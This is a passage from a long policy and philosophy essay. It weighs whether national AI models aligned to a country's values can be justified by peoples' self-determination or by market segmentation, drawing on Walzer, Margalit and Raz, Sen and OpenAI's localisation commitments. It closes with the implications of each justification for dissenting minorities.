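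The argument therefore does not depend on cultural relativism. Someone who defends self-determination can think most Georgians are mistaken and still believe the matter is theirs to settle, much as a mother can think her grown son is marrying the wrong person and accept that the choice is his. Relativism even fits poorly with this right, because a people can have a right to make wrong decisions only if its decisions can be wrong.

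### The right in international law

The United Nations Charter of 1945 bases friendly relations between nations on respect for the self-determination of peoples. Two 1966 treaties, the covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, share a first article that allows all peoples to "freely determine their political status" and pursue their own economic, social and cultural development.

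Cultural development matters most for national models, since an assistant that people consult about religion, history and marriage could plausibly affect it. But the article doesn't define a people or explain how one makes decisions. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant on civil and political rights, partly addressed the second omission in *General Comment 12* (1984). It asked states to describe the constitutional and political processes that let people exercise the right, and complained that many had ignored the article in their reports or mentioned only their election laws. It also called self-determination an essential condition for protecting individual rights, so a government that invokes self-determination to silence citizens is working against its purpose.

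The article is harder to apply to AI companies, because the covenants impose duties on states. States must not interfere in one another's internal affairs, but a company that sells the same assistant everywhere is not a party to the covenants. The right is also hard to enforce. According to *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right*, the only human rights treaties that proclaim it are the two covenants and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, and people have limited scope to bring complaints about it. The case for national models therefore depends mainly on the moral reasons for letting peoples decide for themselves.

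### Why a people should decide for itself

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a free country should generally not help another people fight its own rulers. He thought people learn to value and defend freedom by struggling for it, so they would soon lose a freedom that foreigners had won for them. This reason does not apply when the rulers are foreign or depend on foreign arms, because outsiders have then already strengthened one side. Mill applied this argument only to "civilized" peoples and denied that "barbarians" had rights as nations. Governments in Asia and Africa have good reason to be wary when outsiders tell them what self-rule requires.

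Margalit and Raz start from the well-being of individuals. They describe "encompassing groups", whose culture covers many parts of life and shapes the people who grow up in it. People belong to such a group without achieving anything, and membership is central to how they see themselves. Nations often qualify, and so do some tribes and religious groups, but supporters of Tottenham Football Club do not. When others despise or persecute the group, its members suffer, and sometimes only self-government can prevent this.

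Self-government is a means to the well-being of a group's members, and Margalit and Raz attach conditions to the right. The group must be a substantial majority in its territory, and an overwhelming majority of it must want independence. It must act for the sake of its prosperity and self-respect, so a province can't secede to keep control of its uranium mines. The new state must also be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights and must not gravely harm other countries. Margalit and Raz concede that an impartial tribunal would judge such claims far better than the groups themselves, but no existing tribunal could enforce its rulings.

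Walzer (1980) argues in *The Moral Standing of States* that outsiders can't judge the loyalties and resentments within a country because they haven't lived through its history. They must therefore presume that there is some "fit" between a people and its government, and that the people would resist an invasion. The presumption fails in extreme cases, such as massacre, enslavement or the mass expulsion of citizens. Otherwise, foreign armies must stay out even when the government is a tyranny, although the presumption gives the tyrant no claim on his own subjects, who are always free to rebel.

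Walzer's critics objected that this protects rulers who violate their people's rights. He replied that protecting only states with approved institutions would be like protecting only individuals who hold approved opinions.

John Rawls took a middle position in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), arguing that liberal societies should tolerate some that are not liberal but are "decent". A decent people may have an official religion and no equal vote, but it leaves its neighbours in peace and respects a short list of human rights. Its rulers also consult the different groups in society and answer dissenters with reasons. Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, calls the claim controversial, in part because the list of rights is so short. Another objection is that Rawls's view approves the oppressive use of state power. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* replies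 that a state can use its power to curtail difference without being oppressive. Rawls's standard of decency is useful for judging national models because a country without competitive elections could meet it, but a ruler who decrees a list of values without consulting anyone could not.

### The argument for national models

Those who want national models rarely set out the whole argument. Mensch's complaint that American models shape Europeans' cultural understanding supplies part of it. Fulcrum supplies another part by arguing that countries want control over data and models because these determine what their citizens read. Put together, the argument is:

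1. A people has the right to decide the matters that shape its common life.
2. AI assistants now shape that life, because people consult them about politics, family and history.
3. A few foreign companies decide which values those assistants express.
4. So a people may decide those values itself.

The claim that assistants shape common life is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The studies of political refusals and slanted answers did not measure what readers believed afterwards. The case is clearest in public services. In Gordon (2026), *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, Pak-Sun Ting, whose company builds a Cantonese model in Hong Kong, points out that teachers, hospitals and the police all use Cantonese. A model that handles the language badly would serve people poorly in those settings, even if it did not change their opinions.

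The claim about foreign companies is only partly true. Some of a model's leanings come from its training text, and nobody chose them. Developers in any country can also download open models and change them. But Georgian voters have no say over the default answers of the most popular assistants, which is enough to make the complaint serious.

The bigger difficulty is that influencing a people is not the same as ruling it. Walzer rules out foreign control over a country's constitution, but not every attempt by one state to influence another. Margalit and Raz set aside poorer countries' complaints about economic domination by multinational companies, saying that their own reasoning is relevant to these complaints but doesn't settle them. A claim against an AI company needs a further argument that the company's influence is strong enough to count as a kind of rule.

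One of Walzer's examples suggests how that argument might go. Imagine that revolutionaries in Algeria promise a secular democracy but create a repressive religious regime with deep roots in the country's history. Sweden has a chemical that, added to the water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats with no sense of loss. Walzer assumes that Swedish social democracy is far better, but he is certain that Sweden still should not use the chemical. His reason is that Algerians value their own religion and politics, and foreigners may not override that.

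A foreign assistant that gradually moved a whole country toward Californian views may resemble a weaker version of the chemical, except that users can dispute its answers, ignore them or try another assistant. The comparison becomes more apt if one assistant dominates the market and hides its slant.

It also applies to governments. If Algeria's own rulers, rather than the Swedes, put a chemical in the water that made everyone content with the regime, it would be strange to call the result self-determination, even though no foreigner was involved. Walzer doesn't discuss this case, but he values the political process through which Algerians might change their country, and a domestic chemical would end that process too.

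The conclusion that a people may decide the values for itself could also mean several things. Georgia may build a model that reflects Georgian opinion and offer it to anyone who wants it. It hardly needs a special right to do this, since a church or a newspaper may do the same, although the right would help if another state tried to stop it. Georgia may also choose the model that its schools and courts use, because someone has to choose it. Requiring every assistant in the country to express official values is a much greater power, because the government would be using the right against its own citizens.

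### What colonial rule took away

Nearly everyone accepts that colonised peoples had a right to govern themselves, so decolonisation offers another test. *Decolonization and self-determination* (2015) compares three theories of why colonial rule had to end. Each implies a different condition that a national model would have to meet.

| Theory | What was wrong with colonial rule | What would justify a national model |
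|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalist | It governed people unjustly | It serves people better than foreign models do |
| Democratic | It gave people no democratic representation | Citizens have a say in its values |
| Associative | It shut people out of shared political projects that they valued | People take part in making it and value it as their own |

The evidence for the instrumentalist case is weak, because the national models that researchers have tested rarely matched their own populations better than other models did. Under the democratic theory, it is wrong for foreign companies to decide a model's values, but it is also wrong for a ruler to impose them by decree. *Decolonization and self-determination* defends the associative theory, under which a model could belong to a people even if it performed slightly worse than a foreign one. But the people would need to have helped make it, and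 few governments have offered them that chance.

### Who speaks for the people?

Researchers usually use surveys to represent a people's views, and surveys count everyone equally. But World Values Survey respondents described their own attitudes, and nobody asked them what an assistant should tell their neighbours. A Georgian who thinks that children have a duty to care for their parents may also think that an assistant should not give an opinion on it.

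A people may not have a settled will until its members have argued about it. Walzer's example is Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a military campaign in 1978 and overthrew the government in 1979. Between the campaigns they negotiated with other groups to broaden their support, and had to commit to a particular kind of government. A foreign rescue in 1978 would have cut this bargaining short. Similarly, a survey records the opinions people start with, not the compromise they might reach.

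A government can decide quickly, and other states already treat it as the country's representative. But it can only speak for the people if it represents them, and Russia's list of values comes from a presidential decree and China's from the ruling party. A legislature has a better claim to speak for the people, because opposition members can object in public and a later legislature can reverse the decision. But a legislature can't write thousands of answers, and a law requiring models to respect "family values" would be too vague to determine what those answers should be.

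Public deliberation would involve citizens more directly. Officials could choose a few hundred people by lot, give them evidence and opposing arguments, and ask them to draft rules for a model. Their conclusions would come closer than any survey to what Georgians would endorse after discussion. However, nobody elected the participants, and whoever picks the questions and experts has a lot of influence. An assembly whose draft went to parliament for a public vote and regular review would probably have the strongest claim to speak for the country.

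### From laws to private answers

Even a legitimate decision has limits. Margalit and Raz apply self-government to matters "properly within the realm of political action", and note that on some views of government certain matters lie outside politics. What a woman should think about her father is much less clearly a political matter than the tax rate is.

Suppose the Georgian parliament requires adult children to support parents who can't support themselves. An assistant should tell a woman whose father needs support about the law and the penalty for breaking it. She might also ask whether the law is fair, or whether she owes her father more than it requires. Parliament hasn't settled those questions and arguably can't, because its authority over her actions doesn't extend to her conscience.

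A supporter of national models can reply that states regularly shape private opinion by writing school curricula, funding public broadcasters and subsidising national literature, and few people think this exceeds their authority. An assistant also differs from a friend because the same settings affect millions of conversations at once. Its private answers together have a public effect, as a newspaper's editorial policy does when most of the country reads it.

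A people's right to govern itself is a good reason for public rules about assistants. A legislature could require companies to disclose how they adapt their models, or to present the main views on a contested question. It doesn't follow that the state may choose the answer. A public broadcaster has a point of view, but its audience can turn to other sources, and so can the users of a national model that competes with others. A rule that made every assistant give the official answer would be more like requiring every newspaper to print the same editorial.

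For Margalit and Raz, a group matters because of its value to individuals, and they expect some people to reject the culture they grew up in. This limits how much state control their argument supports, even though the cultures they want to protect include how spouses and family members treat each other. Georgians could lose something valuable if foreign assistants weakened Georgian family life, but a daughter who has rejected this part of Georgian culture gains little from an assistant that keeps urging it on her.

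### When citizens cannot contest the choice

In countries where nobody can safely oppose the government, the argument from self-government relies heavily on Walzer's presumption. He thinks an authoritarian regime may reflect a world view that its people widely share, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether it does. So other states should not use force to make it change its national model.

The presumption doesn't oblige anyone to help the regime. Walzer lets foreigners argue as much as they like, so he would allow an assistant to openly answer a Chinese user's questions about labour protests. Nor does the presumption require a foreign company to build a government's political limits into its product. Mill wrote that a government that needs foreign support to make its citizens obey "ought not to exist". He meant armies, which support a government far more than an assistant that refuses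 to write a flyer. But a company that adapts its model to suppress criticism still helps the rulers against the people, so its deference to local values is hard to describe as respect for self-determination.

The right's conditions also become harder to meet. Margalit and Raz require respect for basic rights, and the Human Rights Committee asks for working political processes. If a national model refuses to help citizens organise a lawful petition, it obstructs the process that is supposed to show what they want, and the government can't cite the resulting silence as evidence of consent.

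### The earlier argument over "Asian values"

Governments and their critics had much the same argument about human rights in the 1990s. In spring 1993, ministers from Asian states met in Bangkok to prepare for the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna. Their *Bangkok Declaration* (1993) accepts that human rights are universal but asks others to bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds. It also rejects the use of human rights for political pressure and affirms that all countries may determine their own political systems.

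However, they limited the right of self-determination to peoples under colonial, alien or foreign domination, and warned against using it to undermine existing states. They thus claimed freedom from interference for states without offering self-determination to the peoples inside them. Non-governmental organisations produced a separate text that same spring, recorded in the United Nations' *Bangkok NGO Declaration on Human Rights* (1993).

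In June, the World Conference on Human Rights' *Vienna Declaration* (1993) kept the phrase about particularities but added that states must protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". It recognises all peoples' right of self-determination. It also protects a state's territory, on the condition that its government represents "the whole people".

Some Asian leaders went further than the Bangkok text. Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, argued that East Asian ideas of society and government differ fundamentally from Western ones. Others claimed that Asian values put order and discipline above freedom. The economist Amartya Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that no set of values distinguishes the 60% of humanity who live in Asia from everyone else. He cited Emperor Ashoka, who ordered tolerance of all sects in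 Indian inscriptions of the third century BC, and Emperor Akbar, who let people choose their religion in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe.

Sen also shows that two of the supposed Asian values, loyalty to family and obedience to the state, can conflict. A governor told Confucius about a man of such integrity that he denounced his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answered that among his people, fathers and sons cover up for each other.

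These examples show that Asian traditions include arguments for freedom, but not how many people accepted them. Sen's more important objection is to using anti-colonial feeling against Asians' own rights. He argues that Singapore's independence from America has no bearing on whether Singaporeans may criticise their government, because the rights belong to Singaporeans. A government could drop the claim about culture and insist only that the decision belongs to the country. Sen would answer that people have human rights whatever their citizenship, so a national decision can't remove them.

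In February 2026, delegates in Bangkok adopted a declaration on AI sovereignty, which is unrelated to the 1993 text. The AI for Developing Countries Forum's *AIFOD Bangkok Summit 2026* (2026) says the meeting aimed to turn developing countries from consumers of AI into creators. A country can want to build models without restricting anyone's rights. But when a government promises a model that reflects the nation's values, Sen's question about who defines those values applies again.

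### Peoples without a state of their own

If peoples have a right to govern themselves, state borders don't limit it. Under Margalit and Raz's conditions, a group that isn't a majority anywhere has no right to a state, though governments must still take its interests into account. The *Vienna Declaration* went no further for Indigenous people. It asked states to ensure their full and free participation in society but didn't mention their self-determination.

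The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, went further. It applies the covenants' wording on self-determination to Indigenous peoples and gives them autonomy in their internal and local affairs. It also recognises their rights to revitalise their languages and control their cultural heritage. It protects the territorial integrity of states, so the right it grants is mostly self-government within an existing country. The declaration is not a treaty, and governments have often been slow to act on it.

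Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of such a claim in AI. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases, and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to train software that transcribes spoken Māori. It turned down a company that wanted to buy the data, and developed a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that lets others use the data only in ways that benefit Māori.

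This project fits the associative theory better than most government projects. Speakers volunteered their voices for something they valued, and nobody has to use the result. A state-run New Zealand model would not be a substitute for it, since Māori are a minority there. But it is still unresolved who speaks for the people, because one regional broadcaster can't consent on behalf of all Māori.

The case supports Māori control over language and data more than it supports aligning a model with Māori values, because transcription software doesn't give moral advice, such as what a daughter owes her father. If Te Hiku built an assistant that did, the limits on private answers would apply to it too.

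### What a small country can reply

A small country has a strong answer to all these doubts. If Georgia does not choose the values of the assistants that Georgians use, a company in California or China will go on choosing them. Georgians did not elect that company's board, and the company has no duty to consult them or publish its reasons. Georgia's parliament represents them imperfectly, but it has a stronger claim to make the choice than a foreign company that doesn't represent them at all. Requiring perfect representation before Georgia may act would leave the choice with the company.

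Dependence is also a practical danger. Ting told Gordon that AI is now so essential that "you don't want to be tethered to anybody else who can turn it off". The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, recommends open-source AI to support local languages and cultures without locking a country into one supplier. It also calls for developing countries to help set safety approaches and technical standards, so that the rules reflect their priorities. Cost is less of an obstacle than it might seem, since Ting's company trained its Cantonese model for about $250,000.

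Such a model won't always remove foreign influence. Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, recently introduced an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. But a country that can change suppliers and retrain an open model has far more control than one that depends on a single company.

The reply is weaker as a defence of compulsory national values. A Georgian who dislikes an American assistant can stop using it today, but she can't easily leave a country that makes every assistant give the same answer. A company's lack of democratic authority is a reason to offer Georgians a Georgian alternative, but banning the others would reduce their choices. Gordon suggests that sovereignty in AI may be "less about control and more about choice". He means a country's choice of suppliers, but a government that fears depending on one foreign company can hardly deny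 that its citizens have a similar reason not to depend on one national model.

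## Is it market segmentation?

A company can sell Georgians an assistant they like without deciding what children owe their parents, or who has the authority to settle it. If Georgian and Dutch customers want different answers, the company can make two versions and let each group buy the one it prefers. This justification needs no theory of morality, but it does depend on people in different countries wanting different assistants, and on the people who choose a version being the ones who use it.

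### One product or several

The marketing scholar Wendell Smith described market segmentation in *Product Differentiation and Market Segmentation as Alternative Marketing Strategies* (1956). A company can make one product and advertise until people want it, which Smith called bending demand "to the will of supply". Or it can segment the market and change the product to suit each group.

Theodore Levitt of Harvard Business School argued for standard products in *The Globalization of Markets* (1983). He thought technology was making people's wants more alike, and that customers would give up local preferences for something good, reliable and cheap. A company that sells one version worldwide spreads its costs over more buyers and can undercut competitors that make many versions. Levitt criticised Hoover, the appliance maker, for planning different washing machines for different European countries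 based on the features people there said they wanted. Cheaper, simpler machines were already selling well, so people's stated preferences were a poor guide to what they would buy.

The same caution applies to values. A Georgian who tells an interviewer that children must care for their parents may choose an assistant because it is good at tax forms, and never ask it about family duties. Fulcrum's worry that national models won't attract enough users fits Levitt's view better than Smith's. The demand that OpenAI describes in its localisation statement comes from governments, and the company gives no figures on what users want.

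### What OpenAI promises not to change

OpenAI has published its rules for country versions, which makes it the easiest company to examine. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments, aiming for ten projects in the first phase (OpenAI, 2025). According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), a big question was how far the company would customise ChatGPT, because this matters to countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

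OpenAI answered in its February 2026 statement with two sets of promises. The first, which it calls red lines, covers every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes", and it commits to protecting users' privacy.

The second set covers products that OpenAI sells directly to consumers, and includes the promise that localisation may change tone but not facts. If the law requires an omission, OpenAI will tell users in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It will also mark anything it adds. Disclosing an omission is much better than hiding it, because a user who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere. The statement doesn't cover what OpenAI would do if a law forbade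 the notice itself.

The statement names one example, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* reports that the deployment reaches over 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers, and lists localising the tools among the next steps. The Estonian side sees this as a way to keep control. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak, who speaks for the programme, argues that if Estonia doesn't steer the use of AI, "it's the market and the private companies that does it". The programme works with both Google and OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on one supplier.

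Teachers can check most of this adaptation. But a curriculum also contains contested values. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country, and some families in the Russian-speaking minority see that history differently. OpenAI's *Edu for Countries* lists Jordan, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates alongside Estonia in its first group, and an education ministry in any of them might want schools to teach its own account of the country's politics.

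### A version for the Emirates

On the day OpenAI published the statement, Semafor reported that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI officials told Semafor that they were designing it for the government's use. The partners hadn't settled the details, but they expected it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and thought it might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". That is one unnamed source's account of what the UAE hoped for, and it doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed.

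Sherwood News' *OpenAI may tailor a version of ChatGPT for UAE* sets the report beside the programme's stated aim of AI "rooted in democratic values". The UAE is a monarchy. It is also an unusually valuable customer. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, which backs MGX, an investment company that bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Semafor suggested that Emirati money might matter again as OpenAI tried to raise a further $50 billion. OpenAI therefore stood to lose investment as well as subscriptions if it disappointed the UAE.

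The project's later history is unclear. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (Gulf News, 2026), a state news agency report, describes a five-year deal with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives much the same account. Neither article mentions a tuned ChatGPT. The partners may have dropped it or may be continuing it under the five-year deal.

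The one system already in use is politically harmless. Abu Dhabi has turned some of its regulations into a form that AI can read, and models help officials check applications to import food. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The system adapts a model to a country's law, and anyone with the regulations can check the result.

Gulf News also reports that 70.1% of working-age people in the UAE use AI, the highest rate in the world. Evidently, people there started using AI without waiting for a national version of ChatGPT, much as Levitt would have predicted.

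Other companies also supply state-backed buyers, as MiniMax did with Humain's Arabic model. Models that states build themselves raise different questions, because their developers don't claim to be following consumer demand.

### When the buyer is not the user

The segmentation argument works best when the person who uses an assistant also pays for it and can cancel, because her choice is then some evidence that it suits her. If a ministry buys an assistant for schoolchildren, the purchase shows only that the assistant suits the ministry. The same problem arises with school textbooks and office software, which parents and employees usually don't choose themselves.

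OpenAI's rules on localisation depend on the type of customer. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, the promises about localisation and transparency apply to consumer products. OpenAI encourages organisations that buy ChatGPT subscriptions, and developers who build services on its models, to follow the same principles, but doesn't require it. The principles therefore appear to be optional for Estonia's ChatGPT Edu, and would be for a version for Emirati officials. Even in consumer products, OpenAI allows exceptions to its limits on localisation for legal compliance.

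| Arrangement | Who picks the version | Are the consumer promises binding? | What an unhappy user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT | The user | Yes, with an exception for local law | Switch to another assistant |
| ChatGPT in schools | The ministry or school | No | Use another assistant at home |
| A version for government staff | The government | No | Use another assistant outside work |
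| A public service built on a model | The government | No | Very little, if no other office offers the service |

The order in which a model obeys instructions widens the gap. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who built the service, then the user's. Objectivity is a default that a developer can override, though only with an explicit instruction, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Suppose Georgia's social ministry builds an advice service and instructs the model to present family care as a duty. If a daughter asks for both sides, the ministry's instruction outranks her request. The model should follow the ministry unless its instruction breaks one of OpenAI's fixed rules.

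OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it expects companies with "overly restrictive" rules to lose customers to their competitors. This reasoning makes sense for an airline's chatbot, since passengers can book with another airline, but it doesn't apply to a ministry that pays benefits, which has no competitors.

OpenAI's other safeguard is that people can always use its consumer products, where its promises apply in full. An Emirati civil servant could ask the office version about a new policy and the consumer version about the monarchy. This helps as long as the state allows the consumer version and its law doesn't restrict the same answers there. The difference between the versions may hardly matter for a civil servant who only uses the office version to draft letters, because employers routinely decide how their staff write on their behalf. It matters much more if the same model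 answers the public.

The red lines still apply to all these arrangements, and a government that used a model to manipulate citizens would break them. OpenAI interprets the red lines, so it decides whether an assistant that praises a monarchy is manipulative or merely polite.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the 2025 document with a version that groups its guidance around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar, which suggests but does not establish that the division between consumers and organisations remains.

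### How costs decide who gets a version

Adapting a model costs about the same whether ten people use the result or ten million. If a company spends F on the adaptation and earns a margin of m on each user, it breaks even at:

n = F / m

If adapting a model to a group costs $2 million and each user brings in $4 of margin (made-up but plausible figures), the group needs 2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 users to cover the cost. The table applies this calculation to some groups mentioned earlier, using rough population figures and treating surveys of adults as if they covered everyone.

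| Group | Approximate size | Share that must become customers |
|---|---|---|
| Georgians who agree that children owe parents long-term care (93%) | 3.4 million | 15% |
| Georgians who don't (7%) | 260,000 | More than everyone |
| Dutch people who agree (16%) | 2.9 million | 17% |
| Speakers of Estonian | 1 million | 50% |

The Dutch who agree with the duty and the Georgians who don't are both minorities in their countries. Only the Dutch minority could get its own version, and the only reason is that the Netherlands has more people. How strongly either group holds its views makes no difference unless its members will pay more for a version that fits them. At $8 of margin, a version for the Georgian minority would need 250,000 customers, which is still nearly everyone in that minority.

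The threshold is probably higher, because only money that the company would not otherwise have earned helps cover the cost. If four out of five Georgian customers would have bought the standard version anyway, the adapted one needs 2.5 million customers to bring in 500,000 new ones. Companies also replace their models often. If a company had to repeat the work for three models while earning the same $4 per user, it would need 1.5 million users.

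A state can remove the threshold by paying the $2 million itself. At a margin of $4 each, the roughly 25,000 students and teachers in Estonia's programme would bring in about $100,000, which would not cover a $2 million adaptation. Someone would need another reason to fund it, such as education policy or the company's hope of future customers. The result may well be good for Estonia's students. But any government can pay in the same way for a version that few of its citizens would have paid for, while citizens who disagree have no public money to fund an alternative.

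### Groups smaller than nations

A defender of markets can reply that these thresholds are falling. According to Semafor, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT through additional post-training because retraining the whole model for each country would cost too much. At the roughly $250,000 that Ting's company spent on its Cantonese model, the threshold would be only 62,500 users, or about a quarter of the Georgian minority.

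Groups can also cross borders. Levitt did not expect local tastes to disappear, and observed that some local foods and music now have a world market because they have followers everywhere. The 260,000 Georgians are too few for their own version, but they could share one with the Dutch majority. Observant Catholics in Poland and Brazil could share another. Versions shared across borders fit the evidence on values somewhat better than national versions do, because people disagree so much within countries.

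A market segment can be as small as one customer. A woman can adapt her assistant at almost no cost by writing one sentence about what she believes she owes her father. OpenAI prefers to let users change as many of its rules as possible, partly to avoid being paternalistic. If a company can suit individuals this cheaply, it has no commercial reason to stop at the national average, and the segmentation argument becomes an argument against national alignment.

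Companies still have two commercial reasons to offer national versions, since laws differ by country and governments are large buyers. Default settings also matter, because many people never change them and a user can't correct a slant she hasn't noticed. A company might reasonably use the country to guess what an undecided user would like. In the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, though, most models barely changed their answers when a user mentioned her country, so a better guess would take deliberate work and would still be wrong for many users.

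### The buyer with bad intentions

The most serious objection is that satisfying demand gives a company no reason to refuse anyone who can pay. If an interior ministry wanted an assistant that steers citizens away from protests, a company that aims only to meet demand should treat the ministry as a customer with an unusual requirement and offer to sell it one.

One defense draws on the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that a company's responsibility is to increase its profits while keeping to the basic rules of its society, in law and in ethical custom. Those rules forbid a lot when the buyer is a private firm, but a state writes its own laws. Ethical custom might still forbid the sale, but someone would have to decide whether the custom of the buyer's country or the seller's applies, which is the question that segmentation was supposed to avoid.

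Reputation is a more practical restraint. Semafor's reporter judged that bad press is the immediate risk when companies like OpenAI censor content around the world, and OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. But reputation protects people only when customers elsewhere find out and care. If the ministry's contract is worth $100 million and the scandal would cost $60 million, the company would still profit by signing. The Oversight Board's finding that models often refuse to criticise repressive governments, even for users in Australia, suggests that a company can restrict speech for a while without many customers noticing.

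Others argue that if an American company refuses, the ministry will buy from someone less scrupulous. This is sometimes true, since Chinese developers also sell to governments. It is a good argument for a sale with enforceable conditions that the rival would not offer, such as notices that tell users when content is missing. Without such conditions, the argument would excuse any sale. It also appeals to the welfare of the citizens, who are not the customers.

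OpenAI does not sell whatever buyers want. It says it trains models to follow instructions partly because it would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yet its red lines against persecution and mass surveillance apply no matter how much a buyer offers, and it defends them by calling human rights "paramount" to its mission. OpenAI needs this moral position to explain why it would turn the ministry away.

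## What does each justification imply for people who dissent?

Suppose a gay man lives in a country where 80% of adults disapprove of homosexuality, and the law punishes sex between men with prison and bans "promoting" homosexuality. He asks an assistant what the law says, what people in his country think, and whether being gay is wrong. Sixty-seven countries criminalise consensual same-sex acts.

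Anyone can check an answer about the law or public opinion, but whether being gay is wrong is a moral question, and relativism, self-determination and market segmentation lead to different answers. These justifications also differ in how much reason they give an assistant to be honest about the law and public opinion.

### What the assistant should tell him

The legal answer could keep him out of prison. He needs to know the penalty, how often the police enforce the law, and whether a message to a friend could count as promotion. Relativism is a theory about right and wrong, so it gives no reason to withhold these legal facts. Self-determination is a reason to provide them, since people can hardly govern themselves through laws they don't know. Under segmentation, the answer depends on who pays for the assistant. He would want all the details, but a ministry might commission an assistant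 that says the subject is unavailable.

Relativists believe that norms decide what is right, so they have more reason than anyone to describe those norms accurately. The assistant should tell the dissenter that one in five of his compatriots doesn't disapprove, and that the true share may be higher because some people won't admit it to an interviewer. His government may prefer to call the country unanimous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on multiculturalism notes that leaders may exaggerate the agreement within their group to strengthen their case to outsiders. Exaggeration also harms self-government, because a man who thinks he is alone is less likely to campaign against the law.

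On the moral question, agent relativism implies that a gay man does wrong if his culture's norms condemn him, and that the assistant should tell him so. A careful relativist would add that norms apply only to actions, so he does wrong by acting on his sexuality but not by being gay. She might also find a deeper value in his culture, such as mercy, that counts against the condemnation. The assistant could then tell him that the majority misreads its own tradition, but not that the tradition is wrong.

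Under self-determination, a parliament can decide which acts to punish, but its vote doesn't make them wrong. If a man asks whether sex between men is wrong and his country has outlawed it, the assistant should tell him about the law, explain that it doesn't settle the moral question, and give the main arguments. The assistant may also give an opinion, because a user who reads "No, it isn't wrong" can recognize the claim and dispute it. A company has some reason to limit such opinions, because it would be giving the same one to millions of people, but that is a reason to present the arguments rather than side with the majority.

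Under segmentation, he is the customer, and he would presumably choose an assistant that tells him he has done nothing wrong. But a company sets its default answer before it knows who is asking. If it wants to please most customers, he will get the answer the other 80% prefer. If a ministry pays, he will get the answer the ministry asked for, within limits such as OpenAI's red lines.

| Justification | What does the law say? | What do people think? | Is being gay wrong? |
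|---|---|---|---|
| Relativism | The law and the penalty | The full split, since norms decide what is right | Acting on it is, while his culture's norms condemn it |
| Self-determination | The law, the penalty and how citizens can change it | The full split, so that people can debate the law | No vote settles it, so here are the arguments |
| Segmentation, he pays | Whatever he needs to stay safe | Whatever he wants to know | The answer he prefers, if the company knows it |
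| Segmentation, a ministry pays | What the ministry approves | What the ministry approves | The official answer |

### Organised minorities, lone dissenters and changing majorities

Suppose gay people in his country form an association with its own norms. A relativist who counts it as a culture can tell him that living openly with a partner is right. But he still belongs to the wider culture, which condemns living that way, so his two cultures conflict like those of the Georgian daughter in Amsterdam. Without an association, he has only the wider culture's answer, like the kind man on Dobu. If the majority comes to accept such relationships, that answer reverses, although nothing about him has changed.

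Self-determination doesn't give the association a right to govern itself. Most gay people grow up in straight families and live all over the country, so they don't meet Margalit and Raz's conditions. They can still claim a part in the country's decisions, which requires freedom to meet, publish and petition. The ban on promotion takes away that freedom, so the majority's decision has a weaker claim to respect than it would after an open argument. A lone dissenter can't expect to win a vote, so he depends on his individual rights. If opinion shifts before the law is repealed, the assistant should report both the shift and that the law is still in force.

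A company would decide by the number of likely customers. Suppose the country has 10 million potential customers, and an adapted version needs 500,000 to break even, as in the earlier example. If 3% are gay, those 300,000 people are too few to support a version alone. But 2 million people don't disapprove of homosexuality, and a quarter of them would be enough. The company would probably also respond to a change in opinion faster than parliament would, which is an advantage of markets for dissenters. A lone dissenter can adapt his own assistant with one sentence, but he has to write that he is gay and leave that in his account.

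### Minorities within minorities

Since the 1990s, political philosophers have debated a similar problem inside liberal states. When a state gives a cultural or religious minority special rights, it may strengthen the group's leaders against the group's women, religious dissenters and gay members. Philosophers call these members internal minorities. In the dispute about AI, a small country resembles the cultural group, the global companies resemble the society around it, and the gay man is the internal minority. The comparison is imperfect because a liberal state's courts can overrule a group within its borders, while no court has similar power over a country.

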